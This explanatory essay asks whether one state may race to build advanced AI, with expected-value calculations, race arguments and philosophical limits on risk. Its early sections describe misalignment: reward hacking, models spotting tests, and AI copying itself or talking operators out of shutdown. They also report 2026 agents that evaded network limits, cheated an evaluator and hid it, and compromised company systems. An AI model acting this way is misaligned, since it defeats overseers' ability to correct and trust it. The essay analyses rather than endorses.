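# May One State Put All Humanity at Risk from Misaligned AI for Its Own Security?

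## What does it mean for one state to put everyone at risk from misaligned AI?

The leaders of a country that develops artificial intelligence (AI) may think that a rival state could use very powerful AI to gain a lasting and decisive advantage over them, an outcome called rival dominance. They may also think that hurrying to get there first makes it more likely that people lose control of AI, and that this would harm everyone, including people in countries that aren't competing. If they hurry anyway, they are racing, which means speeding up AI development, or refusing to slow it, to reach a capability before a rival does. Whether any state has the right to do this is a question of political ethics that governments now face. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, called for a slower pace. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as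 a "sick conspiracy", and China's government also rejected a slowdown, as CBS News reported in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

### Misalignment risk

Misalignment risk is the chance that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people cannot correct, in the worst case ending human control or human life. The inability to correct the system is the most important part of this definition. A chatbot that gives wrong answers is a nuisance, but engineers can usually fix it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses the term "loss of control" in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) for cases where people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

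An AI system could pursue goals its developers never wanted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace this problem to the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for behaviour they like, using the reward as a proxy for what they actually want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Even when the behaviour looks right, trainers learn very little about why the system behaves that way. Many different goals would produce the same good conduct in training, and the differences may appear only in conditions that training did not cover. Tests are only partly useful, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

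A misaligned AI could do this harm without malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about harm as a by-product, as when a system uses up resources that people need. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose hill is on the site of a hydroelectric scheme. They also reject the common reply that people could switch the system off. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so one far cleverer than its operators would have reason to copy itself elsewhere or talk them out of switching it off. This part of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which does not exist. Rendall and colleagues accept that it is uncertain whether its goals would conflict with human ones.

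Smaller failures have already happened. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN Panel's September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. OpenAI stopped the agents, but the Panel is not much reassured, since this does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

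### How a government imposes the risk

To impose a risk on people is to expose them to a chance of harm they did not choose, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who reaches home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on everyone he passed.

A government can impose misalignment risk by building the dangerous system in a state laboratory, by funding and encouraging private developers to build it, or by declining to restrain them when it has the power to. A government that declines to restrain developers cannot easily claim the leniency that some moral philosophers give to omissions, because it has legal power over them that other governments lack. The US government can make laws that bind a laboratory in San Francisco, whereas Norway's government cannot order it to stop. International law has its own tests for when a company's conduct counts as its state's, but the moral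 point does not depend on them.

In late 2026 the United States is encouraging AI developers and, at the federal level, largely declining to restrain them. It also came close to debating whether the government should build advanced AI itself. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But companies still build the technology. Firms in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN Panel's July report, which The National covered in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

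The US government openly urges AI development but places only weak restraints on it. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's new name for AI, to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). On 29 September he had signed an executive order about AI and, with the leaders of six technology companies, an accord on controls and audits. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is voluntary and that the order mostly changes the vocabulary of federal agencies and imposes no obligations on private parties. Under the accord the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times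 in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

This is not entirely permissive. Jay Clayton, who heads the new force, is also responsible for planning responses to AI threats, as Mint noted in *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. In September, California's governor signed bills that set up a framework for independent verification of AI systems and a registry of AI auditors, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But neither the accord nor the order requires a laboratory to slow down, even though more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July calling on the federal government to support an international effort to pace the most advanced development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

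It is harder to say whether China is racing. President Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of the technology, and a month later he called on countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But his government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the government sees the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. China, too, is therefore declining to slow its developers, but whether it is racing depends on why. Trying not to be held in second place is different from rushing to build superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on".

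### What sets it apart from other harm across borders

The worst form of AI misalignment would cause harm everywhere, and no one could measure it, stop it, recover from it or be compensated for it. By contrast, when a factory poisons a river that flows into the next country, the damage is serious but limited to one area. The neighbours can measure it and seek compensation, the factory can stop, and the river may recover.

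The risk from misaligned AI cannot be confined to the state that takes it. Software can copy itself across international networks, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI failures can cross company and national borders. A successful race would make the racing state, and perhaps its allies, more secure, but a loss of control would also harm bystander states, the ones that are neither racing nor the target of the race. Most of the world's countries are bystanders, and they have little influence over the outcome. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to The National, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries.

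Many bystanders cannot check how large the risk is. The Panel warned in its July report that many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems. Britain has that capacity in its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models. But according to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with any security body outside the United States.

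The harm also cannot be undone. People recover from most technological disasters by noticing the fault and correcting it, but in a severe loss of control they could not do this. Compensation would be impossible too. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and survivors living under a system they could not stop would have nobody to sue. Societies let people run chemical plants and airlines partly because the operators carry insurance and pay when something goes wrong, but a state that risks everyone's survival cannot offer to compensate them.

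These features belong to the worst case. People contained the agents of summer 2026, and the companies those agents attacked still exist. How far the comparison with the poisoned river fails therefore depends on how likely the worst case is.

### How likely is it?

Nobody can work out this probability by counting past cases, so every figure is somebody's judgement. The best-known one of September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote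 that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior staff tend to worry more than junior ones, as International Business Times Australia reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Hubinger's figure is his personal view, and Anthropic has not adopted it, as Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'*.

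The company's own rating is less alarming. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also said it had become less confident in its assessment. "Low" and "more than 10 per cent" mostly describe different risks. The rating concerns the company's present models, which Hubinger agrees pose a low risk. He fears superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The rating is still a developer's judgement of its own products, and "low" is not a number that anyone can weigh against a gain in security.

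AI experts were concerned about risks on this scale before the publicity. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts found a median estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, for human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. The mean was between 15 and 20 per cent, probably because a minority gave very high estimates. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of researchers in the same survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The respondents gave these answers before seeing the AI systems of 2026.

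In its September brief, the UN Panel estimates neither the probability nor the timing of severe loss of control, and its members refuse to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. An Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News described a "slight but real potential" of catastrophic harm, but the word "slight" is the reporters' own. In a statement on the July report that the United Nations published, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British Parliament, reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk.

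Optimists described in the Los Angeles Times doubt the high estimates of extinction risk. They expect testing and monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, and they argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. If so, the odds of extinction could be a good deal lower. They also point to the Y2K computer bug and fears of overpopulation, where people adjusted and the predicted disasters never came. This historical argument is weaker, because people could find and repair the Y2K fault, and the dispute is about whether they could do the same with a misaligned AI.

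Other sceptics question the motives of the people raising the alarm. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suggested that some of the alarm could be "PR and marketing" as OpenAI and Anthropic approach their stock-market listings, and cynics suspect large companies of seeking regulation that would keep smaller competitors out. Such motives may well influence what executives say, but they do not explain the results of the 2023 survey, or why a researcher would quit in order to criticise his employer.

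Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from negligible to well above 10 per cent, and there is no agreed method for narrowing that range. A government that races to build advanced AI therefore cannot claim to know that the risk is small.

A racing state is responsible for the risk it adds, which is the rise in the probability of catastrophe caused by its racing, compared with what would have happened otherwise. None of the figures above measures this added risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent if the state races and 6 per cent if it holds back. The added risk is then two percentage points. Hubinger's estimate covers AI development by every company and country, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to Washington or Beijing. The added risk does, however, include any danger that arises because one state's haste leads a rival to hurry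 as well.

### Justified and legitimate

Whether a state is justified in running this risk is a separate question from whether its decision to do so is legitimate. An act is justified if good enough reasons support it, whoever decides. A decision is legitimate if whoever makes it has the right to decide for the people it affects, whether or not the decision is wise.

Suppose a tenant in a block of flats is afraid of burglars and padlocks the shared fire exit every night. Break-ins on her street are frequent and violent and fires are very rare, so the padlock makes everyone in the building safer on balance. Locking the door is then justified, but it is not legitimate, because nobody gave her the right to decide how her neighbours would get out of a fire. If the tenants' association, which does have that right, voted for the same padlock in a building with faulty wiring, its decision would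 be legitimate but unjustified.

Governments tend to defend racing to build AI with arguments like the tenant's about burglars. Even if these arguments are good enough to justify the race, they do not show that a government whose authority comes from its own citizens may decide for the people of Kenya or Norway, who would also be at risk.

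## What is the case for a state taking this risk for its own security?

Many people who want the United States to race China on AI admit that AI could go badly wrong, but they think falling behind would be worse. They also think a government that held back while its rival pressed on would fail in its duty to protect its people. They have made this case mostly in essays, interviews and social media posts, so a fair statement of it has to fill some gaps.

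### The argument in its holders' words

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, made the fullest case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will be able to defeat everyone else. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent systems could do a century of military research in under a decade, so a lead of one to three years might create a gap as wide as the one between the coalition and Iraq. He also argues that nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its submarines and missile launchers.

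Aschenbrenner's greatest fear about a Chinese victory is that it could be permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and rebellions, but a dictator with robot police that always obey and AI that can judge every citizen's loyalty might not. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what China's leaders intend. He also says he does not know what the right values are, which is why he wants a world where people can try out different ones and correct their mistakes.

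In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance worried that if the United States paused AI development and China did not, Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI. *Pope Leo XIV and JD Vance Open a New Chapter*, in the National Catholic Register, reports that Vance does not deny the risks but warns that less benign countries will push the technology forward if America doesn't.

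In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger published his estimate, three Republican leaders responded to the alarm within five days. Senator Ted Cruz said on 10 September that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", CBS News reported. The Argentine news site El Destape reported, in *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, that Cruz said China was setting no safety limits and most technology leaders put the American lead at about six months. He argued that if the government shut the industry down, China would catch up in those six months and then pull far ahead, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves. He added that there had to be a balance.

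House Speaker Mike Johnson said three days later that rushing AI rules into law would lose the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". The next day Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to El Destape, Trump had said in an interview on the day Cruz spoke that the government would raise the alarm and would always have something to stop a robot that people did not like.

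### The argument in steps

Together these statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. A rival state could use very powerful AI to gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. The rival's dominance would be a grave and lasting wrong.
3. Racing makes that outcome less likely.
4. The misalignment risk that racing adds is small, or the racing state can manage it.
5. A government owes protection to its own citizens first.

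Therefore a government may race, even though people in other countries share the risk.

Somebody could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because a safer policy might protect citizens just as well. Aschenbrenner responds that a safety treaty would not hold. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained a state very little. He argues that a few months' lead in AI might be decisive, so a state could gain far more by cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of what racing promises at much lower risk. The conclusion also requires the gain in security to outweigh the added risk, which depends on the estimates used for each.

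A lead in AI may not give a state a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dominance may depend on how far ahead a country is, not on whether it reaches some level of capability first. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The country behind can also copy the leader's models, steal them, or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, since AI that improves itself might still put one country far ahead. A government may reasonably guard against a danger that is only possible, but then it cannot dismiss misalignment as unproven.

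In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if AI became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. This is a serious difficulty for the security argument, because the more power its defenders attribute to AI to show that losing would be a disaster, the harder it is to believe that the winner could control it.

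Whether racing makes rival dominance less likely depends partly on how well American laboratories protect their work. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could easily steal their key algorithms or finished models, in which case American haste would speed up China too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding the most determined theft by a well-resourced state. The benefit also depends on what China would do if America held back, and Rendall and colleagues think that talk of a race may itself push China into one.

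Defenders have two main reasons for thinking the added risk is manageable. One is that researchers need capable systems to learn how to align them, and may later use AI to do some of the research, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. Testing also does little good if nobody will stop when a test finds something dangerous.

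The other reason is that a lead gives a state time to make its systems safe. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe, but with a two-month lead it would have to rush. He adds that once its victory was certain, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first. It also assumes that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Johnson's remark supports them, since he treated even hurried safety legislation as a way of losing.

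Some officials may not care much whether the risk is small. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. For anyone who thinks this way, the case for taking the risk rests almost entirely on how bad it would be for a rival to dominate.

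### Keeping a lead in order to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the fear of Chinese dominance but wants AI development to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

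CBS News reported that he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so they would have "breathing room" to slow down. He had earlier told the newsletter ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. To preserve the lead, he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

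Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state that races has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. Amodei accepts only the second, so he isn't arguing for racing, although he does want development to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He thinks that the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers work.

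His plan needs a bigger lead than the United States may have. If the United States is six months ahead, as Cruz says, it can't slow down by a year or two on its own without falling behind. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading chip controls and copying American models. That might be enough, but only if the restrictions work and China tolerates them. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei by complaining of "narratives of threat".

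### For one country or for everyone?

The argument for racing has a national version and a cosmopolitan one. In the national version, a state may favour its own people. Johnson used this version when he spoke of a threat to every American. In the cosmopolitan version, which gives equal weight to people everywhere, the right country should win because that would be better for the whole world. Aschenbrenner leans towards this version when he says that the survival of freedom and democracy is at stake.

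Cruz has used both. In June he said he wanted the jobs from AI to be in America rather than China, and that it mattered even more that the winner's "values will suffuse AI", as reported in Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026). He said that if the world adopted Chinese AI, it would be adopting surveillance, propaganda and social control.

The two versions need different premises.

| Premise | National version | Cosmopolitan version |
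|---|---|---|
| A rival could gain a decisive advantage | Needed | Needed |
| Rival dominance would be a grave wrong | To the state's own citizens | To people everywhere, and much worse than dominance by the racing state |
| Racing makes it less likely | Needed | Needed |
| The added risk is small or manageable | Small enough for the state's own citizens | Small enough when everyone counts equally |
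| A government owes its own citizens protection first | Needed | Not needed |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly examine whether racing is in a country's own interest. That is a narrower question than whether the country has a right to race, since many things that would benefit a country are wrong. They note that the cosmopolitan claim also assumes that victory by this particular country would be much better for the world. Someone might believe this because liberal democracies seem less likely to abuse such power, and might either leave other countries alone or spread democracy. They focus on self-interest because that claim is less demanding, and they think their objections defeat the moral claim too. This is persuasive for misalignment, because a catastrophe that makes racing against the likely winner's interest would also harm everyone else.

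Even without that objection, the cosmopolitan version depends on trusting the winner. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it, and he puts his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the American constitution. But a Kenyan has no vote in American elections. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. A cosmopolitan therefore has to compare Chinese dominance with American dominance, and can't assume that the alternative to Chinese dominance is freedom for everyone.

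### What a government owes its citizens, and what it may do to others

Governments routinely favour their own people, and few object. Norway pays for hospitals for Norwegians but mostly not for Kenyans. One explanation is that citizens support one another by paying taxes and obeying shared laws. Another is that the world works better when each government looks after a particular population. On either account, a government that carelessly left its people open to foreign domination would neglect a serious duty.

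A state's duty to favour its own citizens gives only limited support for racing, because a misaligned AI would threaten them too. The duty changes the answer only if racing is a good bet for the state's citizens and a bad bet for others. This might be true of Americans and Kenyans. Americans would gain most from an American victory, while Kenyans might gain little and would still face the catastrophe if it came.

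Most defenders of a government's duty to its own citizens accept that this duty justifies helping them first, but does not normally justify grave harm to outsiders. A government may spend its whole flood budget at home, for example, but it may not save its capital by opening a dam and drowning a town across the border. Racing to build AI is more like opening the dam, because the racing state helps to create the danger.

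Defenders can reply that putting people at risk is different from harming them. If the race ends with nobody hurt, the people it endangered will not have been harmed. Every country also puts foreigners at some risk, for example by flying airliners over their towns and sending tankers past their coasts. If outsiders had a right against every such risk, most international trade and travel would have to stop. So the duty not to endanger people must be weaker than the duty not to harm them, and a state's strong duty to its own citizens might outweigh it.

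This reply defeats an absolute ban on imposing risks, but it doesn't settle how large a risk is acceptable. People put up with airliners overhead because the chance that one will fall on them is tiny, and because they benefit from air travel too. If racing added two percentage points to the chance of human extinction, everyone in Nairobi would face two more chances in a hundred of being killed. Suppose a man shot at a burglar through the wall of his flat, knowing that there was a 2 per cent chance of killing the woman next door. She would have a serious complaint even if the bullet missed her. Protecting his family would not be a sufficient defence, because self-defence may permit force against an attacker, and she was not attacking anyone.

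A state's duty to its citizens might well justify an added risk of one in a billion, but it is much harder to see how it could justify one of 2 per cent, unless racing also protected the people of Nairobi from something worse. A defender of racing may well believe that it does, since a dominant China could rule them too. But that argument relies on the cosmopolitan version of the case, and the defender would have to show that racing leaves Kenyans better off.

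## How large a risk could the gain in security justify?

Racing lowers one uncertain danger and raises another, so anyone judging it needs a way to compare the two. Economists and philosophers often use expected value, which is the chance of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100, for example, has an expected cost of £10. On this test, a state may race only if the expected harm that racing prevents is greater than the expected harm it adds:

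(fall in the chance of rival dominance) × (badness of rival dominance) > (added risk) × (badness of catastrophe)

Dividing both sides by the badness of catastrophe gives the break-even point, the largest added risk that the gain in security could justify:

break-even added risk = (fall in the chance of rival dominance) × (badness of rival dominance ÷ badness of catastrophe)

The formula uses only the ratio between the values of the two outcomes, so neither needs an absolute value. It also uses the changes in their probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. If China has a 30 per cent chance of dominating when the United States holds back and a 20 per cent chance when it races, the gain in security from racing is 10 percentage points.

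### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that dominance would be one tenth as bad for each person living under it as the catastrophe would be for each person it killed. If both affected the same people, the gain in security would justify at most 10 × 1/10, or 1 percentage point, of added catastrophe risk.

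The harms of dominance and catastrophe may not fall on the same people. China might dominate only the 340 million people of the United States, while the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. Dominance would then be as bad as 34 million deaths, or about 0.4 per cent of the deaths in the catastrophe. Multiplying that by 10 points gives a limit of about 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,400. Americans gain as much security as before, but the limit is 24 times lower because the calculation now includes billions of people whom racing endangers but does not protect.

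Other assumptions also move the limit a long way. The 10-point fall and the one-tenth ratio stay the same throughout this table.

| Assumption | Largest added risk that racing could justify |
|---|---|
| Only Americans count | 1 point |
| China would dominate only Americans, and everyone alive counts equally | 0.04 points |
| China would dominate only Americans, and each American counts as much as ten foreigners | 0.3 points |
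| China would dominate everyone | 1 point |
| China would dominate everyone, but the alternative is American dominance, half as bad for non-Americans | 0.5 points |
| China would dominate everyone for one generation, and extinction also costs 10 million billion future lives | About one chance in 120 million |
| China would dominate everyone for as long as humanity lasts, and future lives count | 1 point |

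Even if a government can give its own citizens extra weight, as defenders of the national version may say, valuing each American as much as ten foreigners would justify a risk of only 0.3 points.

Defenders of the cosmopolitan version can bring the justified risk back up to a full percentage point by arguing that China would dominate the whole world, including its own citizens. But if American dominance replaced Chinese dominance, people elsewhere would gain only the difference between the two.

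We can also use the formula to work out what someone must believe to defend a given risk. Suppose racing raises the risk that misaligned AI kills everyone by two percentage points and lowers the risk of Chinese domination by 10. If China would dominate everyone, the defender must think domination at least a fifth as bad as death, which many people might accept. If China would dominate only Americans, the defender must think it nearly five times as bad as death for each of them. Some people would rather die than live under a foreign dictatorship, but it is hard to see how living under one could be five times as bad as dying.

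The formula leaves out some harms and benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes other catastrophes more likely, such as a preventive war, in which one state attacks another to stop it from building very powerful AI. But faster development might also bring medical cures sooner. A government that counts the cures should also count the added risk of war.

### Future generations

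Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all future lives. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If their lives count as much as present ones, and Chinese dominance would last one generation, racing to prevent it could be justified only if it added at most about a one in 120 million risk of extinction. If dominance would last as long as humanity does, it would harm future people too, and the limit would return to 1 percentage point.

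The result therefore depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's claim that an AI-backed dictatorship could be permanent. A one-in-ten chance of permanence would give a limit of about 0.1 points.

Some philosophers don't count people who will never exist, because nobody is deprived by not being born. This view doesn't clearly help the case for racing. The subjects of a permanent dictatorship could suffer, whereas extinction would leave no later people to suffer, but if dominance is only a tenth as bad as death, those subjects' lives would still be well worth living.

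Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has some sympathy for arguments based on future generations but has come to think them an impractical detour, because people alive today already have reason enough not to want AI to kill them. He also warns against multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, which include people living in other galaxies, imply trillions of expected deaths from a risk of 10⁻³⁰ (one in a million trillion trillion), and anyone who took that literally could not justify even crossing a street.

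### A fixed limit

A government might prefer to set a single ceiling on the risk instead of recalculating the acceptable risk for every possible gain. The best-known ceiling comes from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he proposed it. His *Should GPT exist?* (2023) defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

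Some readers took this for a forecast. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was the level of risk he would tolerate. He also put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 per cent, but he thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured proceeding with extreme caution. By 2025 he had become more worried, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a book of that name, he wrote that governments needed to be more cautious about AI.

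Häggström treats the Faust parameter as a general limit on the risk from AI development, but Aaronson originally defined it as the highest risk a person would accept in exchange for knowledge. Somebody might accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction to understand consciousness and the origin of the universe, but not to keep China from dominating the United States. Others might accept it only for the second purpose. A limit that one person sets for one purpose therefore doesn't establish how much risk a government may take for another.

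Häggström does not give a figure of his own, but he says his limit is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. To explain why even small probabilities matter, he considers a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI model kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks is a great many for a single product. But he does not think the calculation alone makes such a risk impermissible.

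His argument is directed at AI companies, but a state might claim that national security is worth more than a product. By the same arithmetic, an added risk of 0.04 percentage points means about 3.4 million expected deaths worldwide, and an added risk of 2 percentage points means 164 million, roughly twice the death toll of the Second World War.

These averages can mislead, because the actual death toll would be either everyone or no one, never 3.4 million. A war that killed 3.4 million of a country's people would leave survivors who could mourn, rebuild and learn from the mistake. Someone who thinks this difference matters will want a lower limit on the risk than the expected-value test allows.

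### Repeating the gamble

Häggström objects to a fixed limit mainly because people could use it repeatedly. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for every later model from any company. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

The chance of surviving a series of gambles, each with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of gambles. It is about 82 per cent after 10 gambles and just over 49 per cent after 35, by which point catastrophe is more likely than not. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent over 35 gambles, each one would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06 per cent.

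This assumes that the gambles are independent, which they may not be. If the main uncertainty is whether AI is easy to align, a few safe releases would be good evidence that later ones will be safe too, and the total risk would grow more slowly. But that evidence is weaker when each system is more capable than the last, because a method that controls one may fail on the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that disaster could come long after developers first reach artificial general intelligence.

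A state that gets ahead in an AI race has to keep taking risks to stay ahead. Officials could defend each step by saying that it adds only a little risk, but the gain in security may not accumulate as the risk does. If 35 steps together lower the chance of rival dominance by 10 percentage points, the government has to compare that gain with the accumulated risk of all 35, because comparing it with the risk of each step separately would count the same gain 35 times.

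### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that some things should never be gambled, whatever the odds. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984; first published in German in 1979), he argued that modern technology had made human action so powerful that ethics needed a new first duty, to preserve human life on Earth. His rule was that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*).

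Jonas did allow very large gambles in some circumstances. In an excerpt in the University of Vienna's *Textblaetter Jonas*, he says that preventing the greatest evil can sometimes justify staking everything that other people have, but that securing the greatest good cannot. This leaves room for a statesman to lead his country into a war that might destroy it, if surrender would be even worse. If he loses, the rest of humanity goes on, and other countries can help rebuild his, as they did in Germany and Japan after 1945. Nobody would be left to rebuild after human extinction, so Jonas's permission does not extend to gambling with humanity.

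Jonas's condition rules out Aaronson's bargain, because answers to the greatest questions are a good to be gained, not an evil to be averted. Security is a better reason, but he also required the gamble to be in the interest of the people whose lives are at stake. A president who risks American lives to keep Americans free might meet this requirement, but one who risks Kenyan lives for the same purpose would not, unless Kenyans would be better off too.

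Read literally, Jonas's rule forbids too much. Häggström observes that even crossing a street carries some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. In Sarajevo in 1914, wrong turns and chance meetings helped to start a world war. A ban on any action that might end humanity would therefore forbid every action. Häggström concludes that the limit on acceptable risk must lie somewhere above a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A defender of Jonas can accept this and read the rule as a ban on every risk larger than those of ordinary life. That would still rule out an added risk of 2 per cent, or even 0.04 per cent, but the ban would no longer be absolute, and somebody would have to choose the limit.

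Defenders of racing might even appeal to Jonas, since his rule protects the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence. He argued that if people had lost their dignity and no longer protested, their silence would be the gravest accusation. This is close to Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator whose AI can judge every citizen's loyalty. Someone who believes that Chinese dominance would be total and permanent could therefore say that holding back also gambles with humanity, in which case Jonas's rule favors neither choice. For anyone who expects Chinese dominance to resemble earlier dictatorships, which were terrible but ended, the rule clearly counts against racing.

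### When nobody knows the probabilities

Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can easily refuse because they know the odds. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, let alone of the part that one state's racing adds.

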